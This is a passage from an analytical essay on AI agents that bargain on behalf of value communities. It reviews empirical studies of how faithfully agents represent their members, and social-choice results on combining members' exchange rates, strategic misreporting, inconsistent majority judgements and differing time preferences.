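**Statements that suited everyone tended to be vague.** The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions. Two AI judges, one GPT and one Claude, assessed whether each participant would prefer the statement to a plain AI summary of the majority view. They also rated how actionable the statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for text like a drafted law. The table gives the two methods at the extremes, with the GPT judge's score first.

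| Method | Wins against the plain summary | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own ranking | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One AI model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. The GPT judge's scores support this strongly, but the Claude judge's scores suggest that making a statement specific reduces its representativeness only slightly. No human participant rated either quality. Still, a statement could represent a community well and be too vague to guide its agent. All one hundred members might endorse "protect nature while reducing suffering", which would not tell their agent whether to accept the offer of 4.

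**Users rarely corrected their agents.** Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows each user the contribution she seems most likely to dispute. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Corrections also changed only what the agent wrote afterwards, so the user had to find and fix any earlier instances of the same mistake herself.

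The few users who explained their corrections often wanted weaker claims. One changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others asked for considerations the agent had left out, or for simpler language. The site's instructions may have caused some of the overstatement, since they told agents to open with a clear claim and banned phrases such as "on the other hand".

Low and Duys think people do not bother to check an agent's work when a discussion will change nothing. A deal over a forest would give members more reason to check. But each member of a large community would still have little influence over the result, and reading the agent's work would take each of them the same effort as in a small community.

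### Why satisfied members are weak evidence

People may also fail to check their agents because they are satisfied with them. Ten of the 12 participants in Fell's study strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then gave new scenarios to the participants and the agents separately. The agents never chose the neutral option, though participants sometimes did, and the agents' answers were much more alike than the participants' answers. One scenario involved charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the participant was against.

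Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are. But Fell explains why members might miss them. Each participant saw only her own agent, whose answers sounded reasonable and drew on details she had supplied. The shared bias became visible only when someone compared all the agents. A community could therefore ask every member whether her agent represents her, hear yes from nearly all of them, and still get a distorted picture of its members as a group.

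A much larger experiment found that people were somewhat less satisfied with being represented than with taking part themselves. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people in the US to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities, using three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI model took their views and wrote the budget alone. They considered the first two methods about equally fair. AI systems played all the other participants, so the results may not carry over to a discussion among people with real disagreements.

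Participants also changed their own budgets more after taking part themselves, moving an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 after sending an agent. The gap is small, but it matters for considered values because a member who never hears the other side has less opportunity to reconsider.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its principal's wishes if she told it to write more, cooperate less or state her preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Two members with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because one gives better instructions, and leaders or insiders may well be the ones who know how to write them. In the experiment with real people, those with less cooperative agents tended to be happier with being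 represented. If members learn this, they will have a reason to make their agents uncooperative.

### What people choose to reveal

An agent can represent only what it knows, and telling it things takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, modelled the choice mathematically for a group of two. Each person's agent begins with a default guess μ, which reflects people in general. Her true preference is θ, and the more she reveals, the larger the weight λ that the agent gives to it. On average, the agent expresses

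λθ + (1 − λ)μ

and the group adopts the midpoint between the two agents' positions.

For example, suppose the default guess for an exchange rate is 4, and each member reveals enough to make λ equal to ½. If the members' true rates are 2 and 6, their agents express 3 and 5. The midpoint is 4, the same as for the true rates, because the errors cancel. If the true rates are 6 and 8, the agents express 5 and 6, and the group adopts 5.5 when it should have adopted 7.

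Incentives make this worse. When two people are on opposite sides of the default, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away, but when they are on the same side, each can leave the effort to the other. Members of a value community are likely to be on the same side, because they typically care more about something than the general public does. The agent then understates the shared concern that is the reason for having it.

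Nobody in the model reveals everything, because the model assumes that full disclosure is infinitely burdensome. Using agents never brings the decision closer to the two people, in combined distance, than taking part directly would. But Chen and colleagues show that agents can still leave the group better off overall when direct participation would take a lot of time. They did not test the model on real people.

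### How well models predict individuals

If members don't volunteer enough information, an agent might predict the rest. A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person using detailed information about her. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

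The twins scored 0.748 on a scale of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The detailed information helped more with telling people apart, but the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still only 0.20. Twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This is a problem for representing value communities, because their most committed members may not be moderate in either respect.

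Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had more success with long interviews in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, who also completed surveys. The revised study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the participants' answers to other questions about politics, religion, family and institutions.

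| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible ceiling, since people do not always answer consistently. The best of these simulations closed well over half of the gap between predictions based on demographic facts and that ceiling. But the extra information did not help predict how people behaved in economic games, where they divided real money, decided whether to trust a stranger or chose whether to cooperate. Those games resemble bargaining more than anything else in the study does. An agent that can state a member's opinions on the environment may still misjudge which deals she would accept.

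The two studies also differ in what they asked. Park and colleagues' main results concern standard survey questions, while Peng and colleagues used many new tasks from different fields. A community agent will often face offers that nobody has put to its members before, so Peng and colleagues' less encouraging results are probably the better guide.

### What happens to minority views

A model can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Suppose sixty of a community's one hundred members would trade a unit of nature for two units of suffering. An agent that assumed every member would make this trade would be right about those sixty, but it would wrongly conclude that the community was unanimous.

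*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured this effect with the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The most accurate model, which had extra training on the survey, predicted 57.9 percent of answers correctly but showed only half the spread of opinion found among real people. For Nigeria it kept 11 percent of the spread, compared with 70 to 87 percent for rich Western countries. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored higher, at 63.2 percent, with no spread at all, so judging a system by accuracy alone rewards it for leaving out minority opinions.

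In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models exaggerated the differences between political groups. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent among simulated ones. This is compatible with Ziaei's finding, though it looks like the opposite, if models make people within a group too similar and the groups too far apart. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research on a related distortion, in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too closely correlated.

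Both errors could spoil a negotiation. An agent that stereotyped its own community would overlook the forty. If it stereotyped the other side too, it would miss possible deals. Tomasik's compromise worked because some ecologists might care less about insects than about large animals, and a stereotype leaves out that kind of detail.

### What stronger models could change

Some of these results come from old or small models. Jarrett and colleagues used models with 1 and 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the larger one did better. Current systems could probably write more faithful critiques, and perhaps more faithful opinions. In Chen and colleagues' model, people reveal more when it takes less effort to make an agent understand them, so better systems would help there too.

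However, a more capable model does not make up for missing information. Claude Opus 5.5 is much stronger than the models in most of these studies, yet when given only demographic facts, it did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The improvement came from adding data from hours of interviews and surveys. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, their twins did not improve overall.

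The loss of minority views seems to come largely from how developers train models. Ziaei followed one model through its training and found that its answers at first varied more than people's. Training it to follow instructions then halved that variation and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Making the most accurate model's output more random did not restore the variation. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents, with a similarity score of 0.747.

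Developers could try to reduce these distortions. Park and colleagues looked at eight known ones, including too little variety and exaggerated links between attitudes. Interviews and surveys together removed about half of the typical distortion, and training a smaller model on other participants' answers removed about 69 percent. Before adopting an agent, a community could ask for similar tests and compare the spread of simulated views with the spread of a random sample of members' own answers.

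Better models will help less with problems caused by people and rules. Members will still have reasons to leave the effort to others or to make their agents stubborn. They may check their agents even less often as the agents become more articulate, although nobody has tested this. Limiting how much each agent may say could even out some differences in influence, but Anthis and colleagues have only proposed such limits so far.

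A correct prediction also doesn't give an agent permission to act. Low and Duys acknowledge that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate from her. Even if an agent knew for certain that sixty members would accept the offer of 4, it would still need their authority to accept it for them.

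## How can members' different trade-offs be turned into one exchange rate?

Suppose the hundred members have authorised their agent to trade at a rate that represents them all. Sixty have a rate of 2 and forty have a rate of 8. The agent needs a single rate to compare with the offer of 4, but the usual ways of combining the members' rates give different answers.

### Medians and averages

The median is the middle rate when members' rates are sorted from lowest to highest. Here it is 2, so the agent accepts. When only two values are at stake, following the median amounts to a majority vote, because at least half of the members would take any offer above the median.

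Using the arithmetic mean, 4.4, the agent would refuse. But the community could have asked how much nature each member would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. The sixty would answer 1/2 and the forty 1/8, for a mean of 0.35. That makes a unit of nature worth 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9 units of suffering, so the agent would accept. The members' trade-offs are the same in both cases, so the agent's decision depends on which way the question is asked.

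The geometric mean avoids this problem. To find it, the agent multiplies the hundred rates together and takes the hundredth root, which gives 2^0.6 × 8^0.4, or about 3.5. Inverting every member's rate also inverts the result, so the agent accepts the trade whichever way round the rates are written.

| Rule | Community's rate | Offer of 4 | Same answer if members state their rates the other way round? | Can one member move the rate as far as she likes? |
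|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | Accept | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.4 | Refuse | No | Yes, upwards |
| Mean of the inverse rates | 2.9 | Accept | No | Yes, downwards |
| Geometric mean | 3.5 | Accept | Yes | Yes, but only with enormous exaggeration |

The median does not reflect how far apart members are. It would still be 2 if the forty wanted 800 units of suffering prevented instead of 8. It can also change abruptly. If 11 of the sixty adopted the forty's view, the median would jump from 2 to 8, while the geometric mean would rise from 3.5 to 4.1.

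### Why members might exaggerate

Members who know how the agent combines their answers may give false ones. Suppose the counterparty had offered 5 and the agent used the arithmetic mean. The agent would accept, since the mean of the honest answers is 4.4. But one of the forty members whose rate is 8 could block the deal by reporting 69, which would raise the mean to 5.01. The geometric mean is harder to move. A single member would have to report a rate above 8 million to block the actual offer of 4. If all forty acted together, though, each would only have to report 12.

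Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite a 2005 proof by Renault and Trannoy that shows what happens when everyone behaves this way. The proof covers groups that set a number by averaging their members' reports, where each member wants the result to be as close as possible to her own ideal. Once nobody can gain by changing her report, all but at most one member report the highest or lowest number allowed.

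In the community of one hundred, the outcome would then depend on the highest rate allowed on the form that members fill in. If the form allowed rates from 0 to 9, the sixty would write 0 and the forty would write 9. The mean would be 3.6, and the agent would accept. If the form allowed rates up to 12, the forty would write 12, the mean would be 4.8, and the agent would refuse.

The forty cannot raise the median by exaggerating, because it stays at 2 however high a rate they report. One of them could change it only by reporting a rate below 2, which would lower it. A member therefore does best to report honestly, whatever the others do, as long as she has an ideal rate for the community and likes other rates less the further they are from it.

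Bargaining can violate that condition. If the counterparty is willing to give 4, a member who would accept 2 may report 3.9 so that the agent holds out for that rate. The agent can reduce this incentive to exaggerate by treating the community's rate as a minimum and always trying to get more.

Puppe and Rollmann tested both kinds of rule in a laboratory, where groups of five divided a fixed budget among three public projects. Under the mean, participants largely voted for extremes when they could easily see that this would help them. Under a version of the median, they voted honestly more often, though less often than the theory suggests. The median still produced better results for the group than the mean did.

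Puppe and Rollmann had to adapt the median because, with three projects, the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose three voters each want to split the budget equally between two projects, and each picks a different pair. The median for every project is then half the budget, so the three medians add up to one and a half budgets. The researchers scaled the medians to fit, but this made lying worthwhile again. In one of their examples, a voter wants to divide 100 units as 20, 20 and 60. If everyone is honest, the result is 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By asking for 35, 35 and 30, she gets exactly the division she wants. None of the participants managed to exploit such an opportunity, but an AI system that reported on a member's behalf could find one by trying different reports.

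### Trading among three or more values

Exchange rates have a similar problem, and most communities care about more than two things. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015) examines how a society could agree on numerical trade-offs between kinds of environmental harm. In its example, three voters compare clearing an acre of forest, using a gallon of gasoline and producing a bag of landfill trash.

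| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as one acre cleared | Bags of trash as bad as one gallon | Bags of trash as bad as one acre cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's first two numbers multiply to give her third, but the medians are inconsistent because 200 × 2 is 400, not 300. An agent that used all three medians could give up forest and get nothing in return. It would let someone clear an acre in return for 310 fewer bags of trash, then allow 310 more bags in return for 156 fewer gallons of gasoline, then allow 156 more gallons in return for saving 0.8 of an acre. After these trades, gasoline and trash would be unchanged, but a fifth of an acre of forest would be gone.

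In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) looked for a rule that always gives consistent rates and stays as close as possible to what voters said. One simple rule is to choose the consistent set of rates with the smallest total difference from the voters' rates. For the three voters, this gives 200, 1.5 and 300. But large numbers dominate the total, so the result depends on the units. If voters measured forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the rate between gasoline and trash would change from 1.5 to 2, even though no voter had changed her view of either.

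The researchers' solution is to compare logarithms. Let tᵃᵇ be the group's rate between a and b, and let tᵢᵃᵇ be voter i's rate. The logarithmic distance rule chooses the consistent set of rates that minimises

Σᵢ Σ₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ | ln tᵃᵇ − ln tᵢᵃᵇ |

where the sums cover every voter and every pair of values. The logarithm makes ratios matter instead of differences, so 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400.

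Conitzer and colleagues proved that only the logarithmic rule satisfies a short list of axioms. The rule must measure total disagreement as a sum that treats all voters alike and all pairs of values alike, choose the median when there are only two values, and count the same disagreement on each pair when the units change. The logarithmic rule also gives the same result whichever way round voters compare two things. In the community of one hundred, where only nature and suffering are at stake, it gives the median of 2.

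For the three voters, however, it does not give a single answer. The rates 200, 2 and 400 produce disagreements of ln 3, ln 3 and ln 4 on the three pairs, for a total of ln 36. The rates 200, 1.5 and 300 produce ln 3, ln 4 and ln 3, which gives the same total, and no consistent set has a lower one. If a counterparty offered to prevent 350 bags of trash for each acre it cleared, the agent would refuse under the first set and accept under the second. With many members whose rates lie close together, the tied answers should usually be closer too, but the community would still need a way to choose between them.

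The rule can also overturn a majority's judgement. In another example, from *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019), two of three voters think a unit of gasoline is twice as bad as a unit of trash. One of the best-scoring answers makes gasoline half as bad as trash, because that keeps the rates closer to what voters said about deforestation. The paper also presents a much faster way to calculate the rates, suitable for thousands of activities, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

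The geometric mean is a serious alternative. For the first three voters, it gives consistent rates of about 182, 1.82 and 330, and it never produces a tie. It violates the median axiom, but that axiom is attractive mainly because the median discourages exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters could gain by misreporting their rates under the logarithmic rule, so that rule's advantage over the geometric mean is unproven for three or more values.

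Conitzer and colleagues also offer a statistical argument for their rule. If there is a correct set of rates and each voter reports it with random errors of a certain kind, the rule finds the set most likely to be correct. This argument makes sense when members are estimating the same fact, but it is weak when they care about different things. The 2015 paper expresses doubt that most such trade-offs have an objectively correct value.

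### How strongly each member cares

An exchange rate measures how much a member cares about one concern relative to another, but not how much she cares about either. Two members might both require 8 units of suffering prevented in exchange for giving up one unit of nature, though one has devoted her life to these concerns and the other rarely thinks about them. A community might want to give more weight to the first member.

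In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group should combine its members' utilities, which are numbers representing how each member evaluates outcomes. The theorem assumes that each member, and the group as a whole, judges risky options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It also assumes that if an option is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for some member, it is better for the group. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

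Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people who are sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. An apple scores a for Ann, and a strawberry scores s for Bob. Consider two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails gives them both coconuts.
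- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good for the group. Let x be the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, and let two coconuts score 0. The first toss is worth x/2. The second is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. It follows that

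x = w × a + v × s

where w is what the group thinks it is worth to give Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v is what it thinks the reverse is worth.

The theorem shows that the weights w and v exist, but it does not determine how large they should be. In the community of one hundred, the weights determine whether a trade counts as a net gain or a net loss. If the agent measures everyone's utility in units of nature and weights members equally, each unit traded gives each of the sixty a gain of 1 and each of the forty a loss of 0.5, for a total gain of 40. If it instead measures utility in units of suffering, each of the sixty gains 2 and each of the forty loses 4, for a total loss of 40.

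This is also why the two arithmetic averages disagreed. Averaging rates of 2 and 8 treats everyone as caring equally about a unit of suffering, while averaging 1/2 and 1/8 treats everyone as caring equally about a unit of nature. Members' exchange rates cannot show which assumption is right.

Choosing between them requires comparing how much different people care. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi pointed out that utilities can be added only if everyone's gains and losses are in the same unit, though their scales can have different zero points. He thought people compared how much others enjoy things all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. But he admitted that some comparisons might be impossible. If a group claims to greatly enjoy an obscure form of abstract art that he does not, he may have no way to tell whether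 they really do. Someone who does not share another person's religious devotion or love of wilderness may have much the same trouble judging how strong it is.

One way to avoid the comparison is to give every member the same scale, from 0 for the option she likes least to 1 for the one she likes most. When the only options are to accept or refuse, this gives the same result as the majority vote. With more options, the scale would carry more information, but it would treat someone who barely cares which one is chosen like someone who cares deeply.

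The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not be amounts of wellbeing. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each would then have a higher total utility than two people with 10 and 0, although their total wellbeing is the same. The theorem is therefore compatible with giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain. It also takes probabilities as given, whereas real members will disagree about facts and timing.

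Asking members how strongly they feel gives them another opportunity to exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a common method of training AI, in which people compare possible outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. They analysed versions that learn from several people with different values. In their worst case, one person disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about something that matters to nobody. This can give her enough influence to make the result almost worthless to the group.

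Removing every incentive to lie can also reduce the members' total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that for k people, any method that does so achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility in the worst case, which is 1 percent for a hundred members. This is because, by a classic result in voting theory, such a method must either follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

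Their compromise is to estimate each person's values separately, take the median for each feature of the outcome, and make cautious assumptions where data are scarce. A person then gains little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. But the guarantee applies only if the system can adjust each feature independently, and in a bargain the community normally has to give up some of one thing to get more of another.

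### Adding or multiplying

The agent could multiply members' utilities instead of adding them, as the Nash bargaining solution does. The unit of each member's utility then makes no difference, because doubling one member's scale doubles the product for every option, but the zero point does matter.

Suppose that zero means no protected nature and no extra suffering prevented. After a trade of x units at the offered rate, the outcome is worth 100 + x units of nature to each of the sixty and 100 − x/2 to each of the forty. Weighting each group by its share of the members, the agent would maximise

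(100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x/2)^0.4

This is largest at x = 80, so the community would trade 80 units and keep 20. If it added the same utilities instead, it would trade all 100. If zero means the outcome without a deal, any trade puts the forty below zero, so the agent has to refuse. How much protection the minority gets therefore depends on the choice of zero point.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which method people find more reasonable. They asked US participants to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one case, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for every group. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has by far the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

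Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. When the two methods gave different results, participants clearly preferred the product.

| | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| With charts (three versions) | 145 to 165 of 216 answers | 24 to 38 of 216 |
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |

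The preference for the product over the sum was strong even when the chart was designed to make the largest sum stand out. People also preferred the product to the option that was best for the worst-off group, and to sums with a penalty for inequality. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When both methods favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers without charts chose it, not much better than picking one of the three proposals at random.

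These results give a community some reason to consider multiplying, but the proposals were much easier to accept than the offer of 4, because every group gained something from each proposal, whereas the trade would leave the forty worse off. Participants were also judging benefits for other people and had no moral commitments of their own at stake. The phrase "best compromise" may also have led them to favour the more equal option.

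### Why the rate changes with the size of the trade

The calculations so far use a fixed rate for each member, however much the community trades. This is reasonable when the community gives up one unit out of 100, but most people would want more in return for the last forest than for the first.

Suppose one of the sixty has a rate that rises as nature becomes scarcer. When N units remain, she wants 200/N units of suffering prevented in exchange for losing the next one. Her rate is 2 when all 100 units remain, 4 when 50 remain and 8 when 25 remain. If the community trades 50 units at the offered rate, she values the loss at about 139 units of suffering and the gain at 200, so she prefers the deal to no deal. If it trades 80, she values the loss at about 322 and the gain at 320, so she would rather have no deal. An agent that relied on her starting rate of 2 would value the loss of those 80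 units at only 160 and report a large gain for her.

The value of one thing can also depend on how much there is of another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that measuring one good in units of another assumes that each contributes to the total independently. A member may care less about a forest once most of its animals have gone, even if every tree remains. A mandate for large trades should therefore state rates for several outcomes and limit how much the agent may trade before asking again.

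Units of nature also differ from one another. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman doubt that clearing an acre of the Amazon and clearing an acre of the Belgrade Forest near Istanbul should count as equally bad. If the agent applies the same exchange rate to both, the counterparty can ask for whichever acres it wants most, including those the members would least like to lose. Separate rates would prevent this, but fewer members would have an informed opinion on each one.

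### What a single rate leaves out

A community of a hundred people who all had a rate of 3.5 would have practically the same geometric mean as the sixty and the forty combined. All of them would accept the offer of 4, whereas forty members of the divided community would object. An agent given only the mean could not tell the two communities apart, so it would have no reason to look for a deal that the forty might mind less.

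Members can also agree on a rate for different reasons. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, using gasoline adds one unit of global warming and one unit of dependence on imported energy. The table shows how bad three voters think each effect is, in units of landfill trash.

| | Global warming | Energy dependence | Gasoline as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
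| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The median is 3 if the voters compare gasoline with trash directly, but the medians add up to only 2 if they consider the two effects separately. Whoever decides how to divide the question can therefore influence the rate. The first two voters have the same overall rate but want different things from a deal. An offer that reduced global warming without affecting energy dependence would be worth twice as much to the first as to the second.

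Finally, a single rate doesn't show how sure members are. Someone who says 8 may mean anything between 4 and 12. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people report a range and combining the lower and upper ends separately. If the median lower end were 2 and the median upper end 5, the agent could accept offers above 5 and refuse those below 2. The offer of 4 would fall in between, so the agent would have to ask the members.

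## Can a divided community act as one consistent agent?

An agent that goes back to its members will usually have several questions for them, and the answers must be consistent with one another. Even if each member's own views are consistent, the combined views may contradict one another, as the medians for forest, gasoline and trash did. This can also happen with yes-or-no questions, and when members differ in their beliefs or patience.

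### Majorities that contradict one another

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
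|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority says yes to every question the decision depends on, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. List and Pettit call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. If a community wrote its agent's mandate by voting on such questions one at a time, the agent could reason correctly from the results and still accept a deal that no member wants.

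The conflict can also build up over months. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and a majority may well oppose that.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements, including everything that follows logically from them, if it must also work for any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and make the verdict on each statement depend in the same way on what members think of that statement.

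Suppose a community has three members. One believes that the counterparty will keep its word and that the land can recover. Another believes only the first claim, and the third believes only the second. Three statements then have two supporters each: the counterparty will keep its word, the land can recover, and these two claims are not both true. A method that gives every member equal weight and applies the same rule to every statement must accept all three or reject all three. Both results are contradictory, since the three statements cannot all be true, and rejecting them all means holding that each claim is false and that both are true.

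### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Members can also agree on a deal while disagreeing about what it will do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions of farming and handicraft and a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will build a bridge between the two if everyone in the poor country agrees. Some people there want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure it and expect the bridge only to bring a little convenience. Everyone says yes, but at least one group must be wrong about what will happen. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and thinks it gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

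*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a similar example with numbers. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each scores winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85 percent sure that he will win, so he expects a score of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. But if they fight, their scores will add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they don't.

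The Pareto principle holds that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. In 1995 Mongin proved that this principle conflicts with another reasonable demand: the group should judge risky options as a rational individual would, using one set of probabilities and one utility function. When members differ in both beliefs and values, the group can generally meet both demands only by adopting the beliefs or the values of a single member. Under a stronger version of the principle, it cannot meet both at all. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this result because it assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities.

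Even a shared belief can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own ball. If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so both say the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who hears both answers can work out that each person saw a white ball, so the number is even. An agent that has interviewed every member may likewise know something none of them knows.

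### Members who differ in patience

Some members may want results sooner than others. Suppose one member values a benefit a year away at 0.9 times the same benefit now, another values it at 0.5 times, and each further year multiplies the value by the same factor again. The counterparty offers to protect 10 units of nature now or 13 next year. The patient member would wait, because 13 × 0.9 is 11.7, but the impatient one would not, because 13 × 0.5 is 6.5. Each member would make the same choice if both dates were moved back equally. An agent that adds up their valuations with equal weights would take the 10 units now, but would prefer to wait for the 13 if both dates were far enough away.

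| Dates on offer | Value today of 10 at the earlier date | Value today of 13 at the later date | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or next year | 10 + 10 = 20 | 11.7 + 6.5 = 18.2 | 10 now |
| Year five or year six | 5.9 + 0.3 = 6.2 | 6.9 + 0.2 = 7.1 | 13 in year six |

The impatient member hardly cares about anything five years away, so the patient member's view decides the distant choice. In year five, the choice is between now and next year, and the agent switches to the 10.

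Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if members differ in patience, a collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and stays consistent over time must follow one member alone. Voting usually fails as well, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose payments for groups whose members differed in patience. Three quarters of them favoured the present as the agent does here, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. However, Millner and Heal (2016) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the participants made each choice only once. The experiment therefore does not show whether they would have abandoned a plan when its date arrived.

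An agent of this kind can harm its members even if nobody tries to exploit it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 and a day's work 0.3, but the value of play falls by half for each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Judged today, playing every day is worth 1.0, working every day 3.0, and playing once before working every day 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the three plans.

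### Giving more weight to better forecasters

People with different beliefs can make bets that both expect to win. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what this implies for a machine that serves two principals, such as a couple sharing a household robot or two countries sharing a powerful AI system. Each principal judges the machine's policy by her own beliefs, and a policy is efficient if no other policy looks better to both.

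Critch proved that a policy is efficient only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any observations o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

P₁(o) is the probability the first principal gave in advance to the observations o, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she would now expect from the action, according to her own beliefs. The terms for the second principal are defined the same way. In effect, the machine multiplies each principal's weight by the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose two principals start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If it happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. If the principals share the same beliefs, the weights don't change.

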